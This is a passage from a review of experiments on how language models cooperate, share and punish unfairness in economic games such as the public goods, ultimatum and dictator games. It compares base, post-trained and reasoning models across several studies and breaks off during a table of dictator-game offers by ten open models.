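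The three near-constant cooperators account for much of the average difference between the stages. In the public goods game, all seven lineages together contributed 58% of the time as base models, 38% after SFT and 37% after later optimisation. Without those three, the rate rises at each stage instead, from 28% to 38% to 47%. This check is crude, because a model that starts at 99% has almost no room to rise. Post-training did lower cooperation among the other four in the shared-resource game, from 45% to about 26%. In the traveller's dilemma, post-trained models made higher claims on average than base models, which is more cooperative. These results don't support the conclusion that base models follow a norm of cooperation that post-training removes.

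The evidence is stronger for the memory curse, which grew after post-training in both OLMo and Qwen3, the two lineages whose base models respond to the game. With forty rounds instead of two, OLMo's cooperation changed by +1.7 points in the base model, −13.5 after SFT and −8.9 in the aligned version. In the lineage that starts from Qwen3, the corresponding changes were −6.0, −10.9 and −19.7.

### Following the stated goal

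Post-trained models might cooperate less simply because they better follow the prompt's instruction to earn as many points as possible in the long run. However, following that instruction does not necessarily mean donating less. A player who cared only about the current round would never donate, but the prompt gives a 99% chance of another round.

Suppose that donating costs *c* and gives *b* to each of the other two players, and that everyone stops donating for good after the first refusal. A player who refuses saves *c* once and then loses 2*b* − *c* in every later round. With a continuation probability of *d*, donating is at least as good whenever

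(2*b* − *c*) × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *c*

In the least favourable setting tested, 2*b* is 1.1 times *c*, so the left side is 0.1*c* × 99, or 9.9*c*, well above *c*. Mutual donation could therefore serve the stated goal in every setting, yet SFT models donated only 14% of the time and aligned models 10%. Post-trained groups also earned fewer points than base groups in the donation and public goods games. If they were following the instruction, they were either doing so short-sightedly or stuck in mutual refusal, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

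Liu and colleagues provide a further check by following Nemotron-Cascade, which Nvidia built on the Qwen3 base model, through seven checkpoints. The table shows the percentage of cooperation across the six two-option games at five of these checkpoints. The one-shot prompts do not mention a past or a future.

| Checkpoint | One-shot | Two rounds visible | Forty rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 57.8 | 60.9 | 54.5 |
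| After SFT | 39.0 | 56.4 | 45.8 |
| After RLHF | 50.6 | 58.6 | 38.7 |
| After instruction-following training | 66.1 | 67.6 | 55.9 |
| Final model | 60.4 | 64.7 | 54.3 |

After the stage that trains instruction-following directly, cooperation rose by 17 points with forty rounds visible and became almost insensitive to the payoffs. This counts against the idea that better instruction-following lowers cooperation, which predicts a further drop. The evidence isn't conclusive, because this stage rewards a model for obeying explicit constraints on its responses, which is narrower than pursuing a goal. The rise also shows that comparing a base model with only one later checkpoint can be misleading. The final Nemotron model cooperates as often as its base model when both see forty rounds, though its cooperation still falls more than the base model's as the record gets longer.

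### The same history for every model

In self-play, a model's partners are copies of itself, so an aligned checkpoint may cooperate less because it responds differently to the same history or because its partners cooperated less in earlier rounds. The one-shot results suggest that interaction matters. Aligned checkpoints contributed 8.6 points more than SFT checkpoints in a single public goods decision, but 0.8 points less in repeated play with forty visible rounds. In the volunteer's dilemma, their 2.7-point lead in the one-shot game became a 7.3-point deficit in repeated play, and all seven lineages shifted in that direction.

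Liu and colleagues therefore gave all the checkpoints the same scripted records, such as one in which everyone cooperates and one in which only the partners do. In half the prompts, they told the models that it was the final round. In the other half, they gave a 99% chance of another round and asked the models to aim for long-run points. In the shared-resource game, models held back more when another round was likely, by 6 points in base models, 14 after SFT and 25 in aligned models. In the other two-option games, the likelihood of another round changed cooperation by 3 points or less on average. So post-training made models more responsive to future rounds in the shared-resource game, but not in general.

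Cooperation also depended heavily on the test procedure. In the donation game, models from the three stages together cooperated 64% of the time in scripted tests when the prompt said further rounds were likely, compared with about 26% in self-play with forty visible rounds. The gap could be because the models in the scripted tests chose without first writing a reason, or because the records they saw contained more cooperation than their own games had produced. A cooperation rate that can more than double with a change in procedure is weak evidence of a settled norm at any stage.

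A second test used saved records from real public goods games and covered only the SFT and aligned checkpoints. Each model made one decision with the record visible and one with it hidden. When further rounds were likely according to the prompt, showing the record lowered contributions by 16 points after SFT and 22 points in aligned models. In the final round, the reductions were 16 and 12 points, respectively.

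The final round is more informative because a player who cared only about points would ignore the record at that stage. Models that contribute less after seeing the record may be repaying poor treatment. However, the final-round effects varied so much between lineages that neither average is clearly different from zero. The test also compares a record with no record, whereas a test of reciprocity would compare generous partners with selfish ones. A model that merely copied the contributions it saw would produce the same result.

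### What this means for reciprocity

The two studies seem to conflict, but both findings can be true. In one, post-trained models are worse at predicting how people respond to a history. In the other, they respond to history more strongly than base models do. A model can respond strongly to history without responding as people do. For example, a player who never cooperates again after one betrayal reacts strongly to the past, but that reaction would be a poor prediction of how forgiving people behave.

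The results for the base models are harder to reconcile. The Llama 3.1 8B base model cooperated 98% of the time in Liu and colleagues' public goods game, regardless of the payoffs. Yet in Shapira and colleagues' repeated matrix games, its predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with people's choices. The correlation was 0.36 for SmolLM2, which had cooperated the most uniformly of all the models in the public goods game.

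Part of the answer is that correlation ignores the overall level of a prediction. A model that gives cooperation a probability of 0.99 when people cooperate and 0.97 when they defect has a perfect correlation, but if it plays by sampling from those probabilities, it cooperates about 98% of the time. A base model's probabilities can therefore contain information about how people respond to each other that hardly shows in its play.

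This supports a limited version of the inheritance view. Before any post-training, models can already partly predict when people in a repeated game will cooperate or refuse, and they could only have learned this in pretraining. But this is knowledge of how people reciprocate rather than a tendency to reciprocate. The evidence on the models' own conduct favours the view that post-training matters, since the response to a long history changed in all seven lineages. The change was usually towards less cooperation, though training on raters' approval should have made the models kinder.

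### The missing measurement

Neither study shows how a base model divides money in a single decision, the usual starting point for claims about fairness in language models. Shapira and colleagues' one-shot games are two-by-two matrices, which don't involve dividing a sum. Their bargaining game does, but rejecting the first offer leads to a counteroffer, so the first round is not an ultimatum game. The bargaining game also tests only predictions of what people accept, and a model can rank offers correctly without being inclined to make a fair one. Liu and colleagues included neither the dictator game nor the ultimatum game, and the only one-shot rates they report for a base model are Qwen3's, averaged over several games.

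In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B play the dictator game with 100 units of money. Without a persona in the prompt, it gave away 46.4% on average, far more than people do. The other half of the comparison would be the base version, which is public. Both of the larger studies included it, but its near-constant cooperation in one and its accurate predictions in the other are compatible with its giving almost any amount in the dictator game.

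Measuring that gift takes some care because base models are sensitive to the prompt. When Shapira and colleagues replaced their structured prompts with simpler ones, the share of probability that base models put on the possible choices fell from about 90% to under 10%. A researcher would need a prompt that a base model tends to complete with an amount, and would need to test it in several wordings. The probability of each amount would be more useful than an average, because the inheritance view predicts two peaks, one at zero and one near half, as in human data. If the base model shows both peaks and the tuned model puts nearly all its probability on half, post-training has selected one of the two human habits. If the base model rarely gives half in any wording, that would suggest that the tuned model's equal splits come mostly from post-training.

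## Whether models punish unfairness as people do

A model may share money only because raters preferred considerate answers, whatever it learned from human text. Punishment is harder to explain this way, because a player who refuses an unfair offer, or pays to take money from a free rider, leaves both sides with less. If models learned fairness from human text, which contains many examples of indignation and revenge, they should punish in roughly the same situations as people do, whereas if post-training makes them agreeable, they should punish less than people.

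One weakness of the test is that raters might approve of standing up to unfair treatment. Another is that a model that rejects $2 loses no real money. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes a person's rejection as a sacrifice to enforce a fairness norm, and cites earlier work for the view that a machine's rejection lacks that social meaning. A model's rejections can show what behavior it has learned, but not what it would give up to punish unfairness.

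### Refusing a low offer

In an early and influential study, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) had five of OpenAI's GPT-3 models simulate the responder in a $10 ultimatum game. Each prompt described an offer between two named people, such as Mr. Wagner proposing to keep $6 and give Ms. Huang $4, and ended with "Ms. Huang decides to". The researchers compared the probabilities of "accept" and "reject" for every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10, across 10,000 pairs of names. The models were therefore predicting what a character would do, not choosing for themselves.

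Only the most capable of the five models, text-davinci-002, reproduced the human pattern. It predicted that people would almost always accept offers of half or more and would rarely accept $0 or $1. Two of the others predicted acceptance and one predicted rejection, whatever the offer. The last gave even an offer of nothing a 60% chance of acceptance, and its predictions changed little as the offers improved.

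The names affected text-davinci-002's predictions. It gave a man a 60% chance of accepting $2 from a woman, and a woman a 20% chance of accepting $2 from a man. Experiments with people have not found a consistent gender difference, so published acceptance rates alone would not explain such a large one. The model was probably also using what it had learned about men and women from other text, including stereotypes. But Aher and colleagues say the models had almost certainly been trained on descriptions of the classic experiments. To address this, they wrote new variants of the other three experiments in their paper, but not of the ultimatum game.

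None of the five models was a base model, which weakens the result as evidence for inheritance. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post whose replies quote OpenAI's documentation, reports that OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given the top score of 7 out of 7. Human approval therefore influenced its training, although OpenAI did not use RLHF on this series until text-davinci-003. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* lists the whole series, down to the small text-ada-001, separately from the base GPT-3 models.

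Four instruction-tuned models failed to reproduce the human curve, so instruction tuning alone does not produce it. No base model was tested, so whether pretraining alone can produce it remains open. The role of model size is also uncertain. Aher and colleagues say larger models produce better simulations, but the model ranked just below text-davinci-002 was text-davinci-001, an earlier release in the same line, so different training could explain the improvement as well as size.

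*Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* tested both base and instruction-tuned GPT-3 models on scenarios in which one party offers another a generous, equal or stingy share of something. Larger instruction-tuned models recommended rejecting stingy offers more often than smaller ones did, but the base models showed no such trend. The paper suggests that examples of fair dealing in the training text could explain the trend, but that instruction tuning must also play a crucial role.

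However, rejection in these scenarios doesn't punish anyone, because the proposer keeps their share. A responder who refuses *s* dollars out of 10 loses *s* dollars, and the gap between the two players' payoffs grows from 10 − 2*s* to 10 − *s*. A responder motivated by self-interest or by Fehr and Schmidt's inequality aversion would never do this. The larger tuned models may have learned that a person should turn down an insulting offer, whether or not doing so hurts the proposer.

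Results for GPT-4 suggest that a model can imitate people's rejection of low offers but accept such offers when it answers as itself. When Mei and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the lowest offer it would accept, it most often named $1 out of $100. Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, told GPT-4 to impersonate "a human called Jerry" and collected ten answers for each possible offer out of $10. A responder trained to copy those answers rejected offers below 20%, and a proposer trained by trial and error to maximize its earnings against that responder settled on keeping $8. That threshold is still lower than in the human studies they cite, where people often reject offers below 30%. The experiments used different prompts, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with models inheriting the human pattern and post-training making the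 assistant more accommodating than the people it can imitate.

### Sadness, disgust and anger

In human experiments, sad responders reject unfair offers more often than happy or neutral responders do, and disgust also raises rejection. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same holds for models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 families. They induced emotions by putting an emotional persona or story in the prompt, or by adding a steering vector to the model's internal activations. Each model then accepted or rejected every unfair whole-dollar offer from sums of $5 to $15.

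In most of the models, sadness and disgust raised the rejection rate, as they do in people. The main exception was the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 3 7B, where the effects were weaker or the opposite of those in people. Tak and colleagues caution that the models may match people because researchers have studied the ultimatum game so widely that the training data probably describe how emotions affect it.

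Their other experiments give this explanation mixed support. In human studies, angry people recommend less help for welfare recipients, but anger often led the models to recommend more. This fits the explanation, which predicts that models will match people better in some tasks than in others. But models do not always reproduce findings they are familiar with. The endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for an object they own than they would pay to get it, is one of the best-known results in behavioural economics, yet all the models tested showed the opposite. Tak and colleagues suggest that post-training for helpfulness may have taught models to ask a fair price instead of the highest one they could get. If so, post-training has overridden this human habit while leaving another well-documented one in place.

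The ultimatum experiment also lacked fair offers as a control, so it cannot show whether a sad model punishes unfairness more or refuses more offers of any kind. The second explanation is plausible, because a prompt that induced fear made Qwen3-4B turn down every gamble in another of the tests. Including equal splits would separate the two, since sadness should not make a fair-minded responder reject them.

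*Outraged AI* (2025) studies punishment by an onlooker instead of the victim. People and models played the same 60-trial game, in which they watched one player divide money with another, reported their emotions and decided whether to punish. The paper's conclusion, stated in its title, is that models "prioritise emotion over cost" when they enforce fairness. That would make sense for a system trained on a great deal of text about what makes people angry but that has never had to pay for anything. However, the emotions models report, like the reasons they give for their offers, may not show what caused their decisions.

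### Punishing free riders in a group

These tests all concern separate decisions about how one person treated another. In groups, punishment can also stop people from living off others' contributions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested whether punishment has this effect on models. Level-*k* theory ranks players by how many steps ahead they reason.

Teo copied the design of a well-known experiment on people by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter. Four players stay together for ten rounds. In each round, everyone receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot, and each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player. In one version, players then see what the others contributed and can assign each of them up to 10 punishment points. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and removes 3 from the target, who does not learn who assigned it.

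A player who contributes nothing instead of all 20 tokens gains 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 12 tokens. Other players could cancel that gain by spending only 4 tokens in total on four punishment points. Punishment can therefore make free riding unprofitable if some players are willing to spend tokens on it. In the human experiments that Teo cites, the option to punish raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens.

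Teo ran the game with instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, given in billions of parameters. The last column shows how much more punishment a player received for each extra token contributed. A positive number means the models punished generous players more.

| Model size | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
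|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

Contributions fell slightly at every size, although every model had room to increase them. The contrast with people is smaller than it looks, partly because none of these models could have gained 12 tokens, since even the 32B model already contributed 8.01 out of a possible 20. Human contributions also decline by about 0.9 tokens a round without punishment, which gives punishment a large decline to reverse, whereas the models' contributions generally stayed level or rose.

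The 1.5B, 7B and 14B models punished high contributors more than low ones. Some people do this too, and Herrmann and colleagues found that the rate varies between societies. A common explanation is revenge, in which free riders strike back at cooperators they suspect of punishing them. Teo looked for revenge by correlating the punishment each player received in one round with the punishment it gave in the next. The correlations were close to zero at every model size, between −0.13 and 0.12. In the 1.5B and 14B models, the tendency to punish generous players was already strong in the first round, when nobody had anything to avenge. In that round, the 7B model instead punished low contributors more than high ones.

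The published prompts could explain the lack of revenge more simply. The punishment prompt lists the current round's contributions and the cost of punishing, but not earlier rounds, any punishment the player has received, or the rule that makes contributions valuable to the group. A model that sees only this prompt can't retaliate, and may not recognise a low contributor as a free rider. None of the published contribution prompts mentions that others can punish. If these are the complete prompts, as Teo states, the experiment is a poor test of whether a model would punish, or respond to the threat of punishment, if it understood the situation.

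Teo tested whether the word "punishment" itself lowered contributions by running four of the model sizes with the same payoffs under the labels "deduction", "fee", "points" and "punishment". Harsher labels did not consistently lower contributions, and "punishment" produced the highest contributions of the four labels at three of the sizes. Teo concludes that the cost of the sanctions, rather than their name, reduced cooperation.

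That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the test varied the punishment's name but never its cost. The name made a large difference, though the effects did not line up with how harsh the names sound. The 14B model contributed 5.92 tokens in the final round under "points" and 10.70 under "punishment", a gap more than twice as large as the effect of introducing punishment. With the label "fee", the 7B model contributed 16.03 tokens, slightly more than it did without punishment.

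Teo cautions that the tendency to punish high contributors needs replication because it changes direction with model size and shifts considerably with the wording. Teo also notes that the program that read the models' answers recorded zero punishment when it couldn't find a number, so actual punishment was probably higher than recorded. This error could explain part of the apparent lack of retaliation. If a random third of the answers were wrongly recorded as zero, the measured slope would shrink by a third and the correlations would weaken too, although Teo argues that the false zeros hardly affect either.

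### Judging one act and sustaining cooperation

Models seem better at recognising how people react to a single unfair act than at using punishment to keep a group cooperating. Other results for the same Qwen models support this distinction. Teo asked them how much they would contribute if the other three players each contributed a stated amount. For every extra token from the others, the 32B model added between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens, depending on the sampling temperature (how random its output is). People who match others' contributions add 0.5 to 0.7. Smaller models responded less. The 32B model therefore reciprocated much as people do when asked about one situation at a time, but its contributions over ten rounds did not decline as people's do.

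The 32B model also punished low contributors more than high ones, as a norm of fairness would require. Each extra token contributed costs a player 0.6 tokens. If the slope in the table counts punishment points, it also reduced the player's punishment by 0.25 points, saving 0.75 tokens. On that reading, the group's punishments made contributing slightly profitable on average, but contributions did not rise.

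Models also give conventional verdicts on single wrongs outside laboratory games. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, larger instruction-tuned models more often recommended a proportionate punishment. In one scenario, a company breaks its employees' contracts, and the staff can strike, take some pens from the office or cut off the chief executive's head. However, when the researchers asked text-davinci-003 for advice in conversation, it first recommended the lenient option in 7 of 9 cases. This leniency is consistent with raters rewarding gentle answers.

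The evidence on single offers favours the view that models inherit fairness norms from human text, with post-training also playing a large part. Models can reproduce human rejection rates and some effects of emotion, and human text is the obvious source of that knowledge. But the clearest cases come from tuned models, and the game is so well known that they may have learned its usual results rather than the norm behind them.

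The group results favour the view that models hold no settled norm. Models that had inherited a human norm should punish free riders, and models with a habit of politeness should be reluctant to punish anyone, least of all the most generous player. The Qwen models fit neither prediction, and which players they punished changed with model size and prompt wording. All of them were small, instruction-tuned models from one family, so the experiment cannot show what post-training changed. It also did not cover reasoning models, which Li and Shirado found punish less often than other models.

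A different kind of group experiment fits the post-training view better. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), AI agents deliberated about the rules for their own group, in 30 runs across three environments. They proposed many penalties, but always for an overseer or the simulation itself to administer, and never proposed that members pay to punish one another. Peer punishment did appear when the researchers instead evolved rules by selection. An assistant trained to avoid confrontation might well prefer to leave enforcement to an authority. But most human societies also discourage private revenge in favour of courts and fines, so the agents could have learned this preference from human text.

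## How training to reason changes giving and punishment

Reasoning training rewards correct solutions, not sharing or fairness, so if a model divides money differently afterwards, the change is a side effect. The post-training view allows for this, because a habit learned from raters' approval could weaken once developers train for something else. The inheritance view does too, because a model trained to solve problems may write less like the stories in its training text and more like the game-theory textbooks.

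### Six games with and without reasoning

Li and Shirado compared an ordinary model with a reasoning model from each of four families in three games of giving and three of punishment. The prompts set no goal and left preferable strategies, trust and future interaction uncertain. Each cell in the table gives the ordinary model's result first and the reasoning model's second. Figures without a percentage sign are the number of trials, out of 100, in which the model gave or punished.

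| Game | GPT-4o, o1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-V3, R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator: average gift | 50%, 42% | 47%, 30% | 49%, 28% | 41%, 32% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 95, 16 | 96, 3 | 3, 0 | 100, 96 |
| Public goods | 96, 20 | 100, 2 | 23, 0 | 99, 93 |
| Ultimatum: lowest acceptable share | 10%, 7% | 9%, 8% | 10%, 22% | rose |
| Second-party punishment | 13, 4 | 100, 74 | 90, 79 | fell |
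| Third-party punishment | 98, 59 | 100, 81 | 95, 100 | rose |

In every model family, the reasoning version gave less in every giving game, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude with extended thinking still contributed to the public good in 93 trials, while o1 did so in 20. DeepSeek-V3 had little room to drop in the prisoner's dilemma because, even without a reasoning mode, it kept its points in 97 trials, although it gave away almost half in the dictator game.

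In the dictator game, three of the four reasoning models gave less and so came closer to human behavior, moving from well above the human average of 28% to near it. o1's average moved less, but its gifts became more varied. It gave nothing in 16 trials, and its published mean and standard deviation are consistent with giving exactly half in the other 84. Peaks at zero and half resemble human giving more than DeepSeek-R1's gifts do, which were close to 28% in nearly every trial. In the prisoner's dilemma, three of the reasoning models' cooperation rates fell below the human average of about 37% that *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* cites for one-shot games.

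Punishment did not fall in every case. DeepSeek-R1 never contributed to the public good, yet it refused offers below about 22% and paid to punish in every third-party trial. A purely self-interested player would not refuse such offers or pay to punish. GPT-4o punished a wrong against someone else in 98 trials but a wrong against itself in only 13, the reverse of the usual human pattern. One reason may be that raters approve of defending others more than of retaliating. o1 showed the same preference but punished less often, so training to reason seems to have weakened this tendency without removing it.

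### What happens in groups

Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game, without telling them how long it would last. Groups of GPT-4o gained 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 gained 740. These totals seem to leave out the points that players received each round. If so, GPT-4o contributed about 98% of the time and o1 about 19%, because each contribution adds 100 points to the group's wealth and full cooperation would add 4,000.

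In groups of two GPT-4o and two o1 players, GPT-4o started with a contribution rate of 95% and o1 with 20%. o1 then contributed more and GPT-4o less, and the overall rate ended below 50%. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding, but groups with more o1 players earned less.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a 15-round game that gave them a way to enforce cooperation. In each round, every agent joined either a sanctioning institution, whose members could reward and punish each other, or one without sanctions. Each agent then decided how many of 20 tokens to put into its institution's pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the members. Members of the sanctioning institution could spend up to 20 more tokens on rewards and punishments. Each token spent either gave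 another member 1 token or took away 3. An agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

| Model | Average contribution | Choices of the sanctioning institution | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
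| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues class the first four models, all ordinary ones, as increasingly cooperative. Llama matched the average contribution of 18.3 tokens made by people in the experiment that the researchers had adapted. o1-mini defected more and more, and eventually contributed nothing. o3-mini at low and medium effort hardly changed, usually contributing about half its tokens. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between cooperation and defection.

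Contributing more did not always mean earning more. GPT-4o mini contributed more than o1-preview but earned less, because punishment is wasteful. A reward moves one token from one agent to another, while a punishment costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3. If agents keep the sanctioning tokens they don't spend, the average payoff is

40 + 0.6 × contribution − 4 × tokens spent on punishment

By this formula, each o3-mini agent at high effort spent about 2.6 tokens a round on punishment, more than any other model, and each GPT-4o agent spent almost none. Reasoning evidently had not made o3-mini unwilling to punish. But every model in the table gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people gave 1.66 punishments for each reward.

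The experiment has only one run each for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort. OpenAI made all the reasoning models, so their low contributions could reflect something about that company's training. OpenAI's two ordinary models contributed more than its reasoning models, but the two groups may also differ in other ways.

### Three explanations

These differences between models could have three causes, and each needs its own comparison:

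- **New weights.** Reasoning training may change the model so that it gives less even when it answers at once. To isolate this, researchers need one model from just before and just after reasoning training, with both versions answering immediately.
- **More computation at the moment of choice.** Writing out steps may change the decision whatever the model's training. A comparison of the same weights with reasoning on and off isolates this.
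- **Reading the game as a problem with a correct answer.** A model may treat the game like an exam question and look for the move that earns it the most. To isolate this, researchers need to keep the weights and the amount of reasoning fixed and change the stated goal or the framing.

A comparison of GPT-4o with o1 mixes all three. Because OpenAI released the two models within months of each other, Li and Shirado assume that they share training data and algorithms, but could not check this.

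They did test the effect of computation separately, by making GPT-4o list a set number of reasoning steps before it chose. Cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% without added steps to 33% with fifteen, and most of the fall came by the fifth or sixth step. They also showed GPT-4o its first answer and asked it to reflect and answer again, which cut cooperation by 58%. This test is weaker evidence, because a model that defers to users may treat the request as a sign that its first answer was wrong.

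But other tests with fixed weights showed little or no drop in cooperation. Claude cooperated almost as much with extended thinking, a mode of the same model, as without it. o3-mini contributed more on average as its reasoning effort rose, although at high effort its contributions split between large and very small. In the 25-model comparison, turning on thinking lowered cooperation by only 0.5 percentage points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

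*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. It had models play four repeated games with and without written reasoning. In one game, when Llama 3.3 70B could see the last 80 rounds, it cooperated 100% of the time if it gave only its choice and 6.9% of the time if it reasoned first. In the other three games, it cooperated 100% of the time even with reasoning.

The kind of reasoning matters as well. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on examples from the public goods game in which the reasoning looked ahead to later rounds. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in a trust game not used in the fine-tuning. Although they selected the examples for their style of reasoning rather than the final choice, 98% ended in cooperation, so Mistral may partly have learned to cooperate whatever the reasoning.

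Computation alone therefore doesn't explain the results, and what models write suggests that how they interpret the task also contributes. In one of GPT-4o's five-step reasoning chains, the last step was to ensure self-interest, a goal the prompt had not set. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasons agents gave for their decisions. Appeals to cooperation were 63 percentage points more common among the increasingly cooperative agents than among the defecting ones, and appeals to Nash equilibrium were 32 points less common. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times across its runs of a task in which agents lost nothing by helping others. As with any stated reasons, this text may justify a choice without having caused it.

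*HarvestBench* (2026) provides better evidence because it varies the instruction and the reasoning separately. It measures whether agents will pay to avoid killing animals. When the prompt included a moral instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 killed 4.5% of the animals with reasoning and 94.3% without it. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 5.4% and 60.9%. With a neutral prompt, the kill rate was above 90%, and turning reasoning off raised it by at most 8 points. Reasoning helped these two models pursue the goal in the prompt, which in this case was moral.

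The same design could easily be used to study fairness, although sparing animals is different from dealing fairly with another player. Researchers could run the prisoner's dilemma with an instruction to be fair, an instruction to earn the most points, and no instruction, each with reasoning on and off. If reasoning makes a model act more in line with whatever goal it has, it should raise cooperation when the model is told to be fair and lower it when the model is told to earn the most points. The condition without an instruction would then show which goal the model defaults to.

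The effect of the new weights is the hardest to isolate because developers rarely release the version of a model from just before reasoning training. Most of the evidence on it comes from ordinary models of the newer generation.

### Whether the pattern holds in 2026

Newer reasoning models still defect in one-shot dilemmas, but so do newer models without reasoning. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, a Qwen3 model and GPT-4o on four such games. All except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Gemini did so with reasoning on and off, and the Qwen model is not a reasoning model. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% in the public goods game.

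Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on written reasoning from earlier models, including those meant to answer directly. If so, the new-weights explanation would apply to ordinary models too. But their design leaves the other two explanations open. They told every model to maximise its own points, which Li and Shirado had not done, and this instruction could produce defection by itself. They also asked every model, including Qwen, to reason step by step, except the non-reasoning Gemini. Even that Gemini setting may not be a clean control, because the lowest thinking level on a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash still involves a little reasoning, according to *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026).

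Models that defect in these games can also switch to cooperating when they calculate that it is the better choice. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was to them. Without that information, eight of the nine defected essentially every time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and GPT-4o was again the exception. When told that the other player was 100% similar, six of the nine always cooperated. Their reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and rarely about the total for both players.

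Suppose a player in Li and Shirado's version of the game expects the other player to make the same choice with probability *p*, and otherwise to keep the points. Giving earns 200*p* on average and keeping earns 100, so giving earns more whenever *p* is above one half. A model can follow this argument without any norm of fairness, but it must treat its own choice as evidence of what the other player will do, which is controversial in decision theory. GPT-5.4 mini kept its points at every level of similarity, and tended to treat the other player's decision as independent of its own.

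Results from repeated games are more favourable to reasoning models. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds, compared with 43% to 57% for three older models without reasoning. The newer models reciprocated strongly, cooperating 91% of the time with a generous partner and 18% with an exploitative one.

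As with GPT-4o and o1, the two generations compared here differ in much more than reasoning. De Melo and colleagues also asked the newer models to explain every move but kept explanations out of the older models' main runs. They recommend varying the amount of reasoning in a single model, but they did this only in the harmony game, a variant in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the other does. The older models still cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were matching their partner. The newer models always cooperated at their default settings and failed to cooperate only once with reasoning at its minimum. Their better grasp of the payoffs therefore seems to come at least partly from their weights. The older models' failures also suggest that some of what looks like a social norm in such models may be a failure to understand the game.

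When reasoning models played the prisoner's dilemma against a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in all 90 final rounds, Gemini 3 in 55 and GPT-5.2 in none. GPT-5.2 defected even when it had predicted that its partner would probably cooperate. All three models can work out that defecting in the last round earns more, so whether they defect must depend on something other than reasoning ability.

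For costly punishment, Li and Shirado's comparison of older models remains the main evidence, and there the effect of reasoning differed between families.

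## What persona prompts and internal steering change

Researchers can change how a model divides money without further training by presenting the same payoffs as a different kind of situation, asking the model to play a particular person, or altering the network's internal activity while it writes. Whether such changes mean the model had no fairness norm to begin with depends on how much each method changes its choices and how it divides money when none of them is used.

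### Ten open models as dictators

A Federal Reserve working paper, *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), tested all three methods on one game. Ten open models each received a sum of money and chose what share to offer a second player. If that player refused, the model kept everything. A refusal can't hurt the model, so this is in effect a dictator game, and a self-interested model offers nothing.

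Cook and colleagues described the game in three ways. The model was either Player A in a story about two players, a player dividing the money with the user, or an adviser to Player A. The size of the sum made almost no difference. These are the offers that their regression gives when the model did not have to explain its choice:

| Model | As Player A | Dividing with the user | Advising Player A |
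|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 54% | 51% | 53% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 51% | 29% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 49% | 49% | 44% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 47% | 34% | 35% |
| Phi 4 | 45% | 54% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45% | 46% | 1% |
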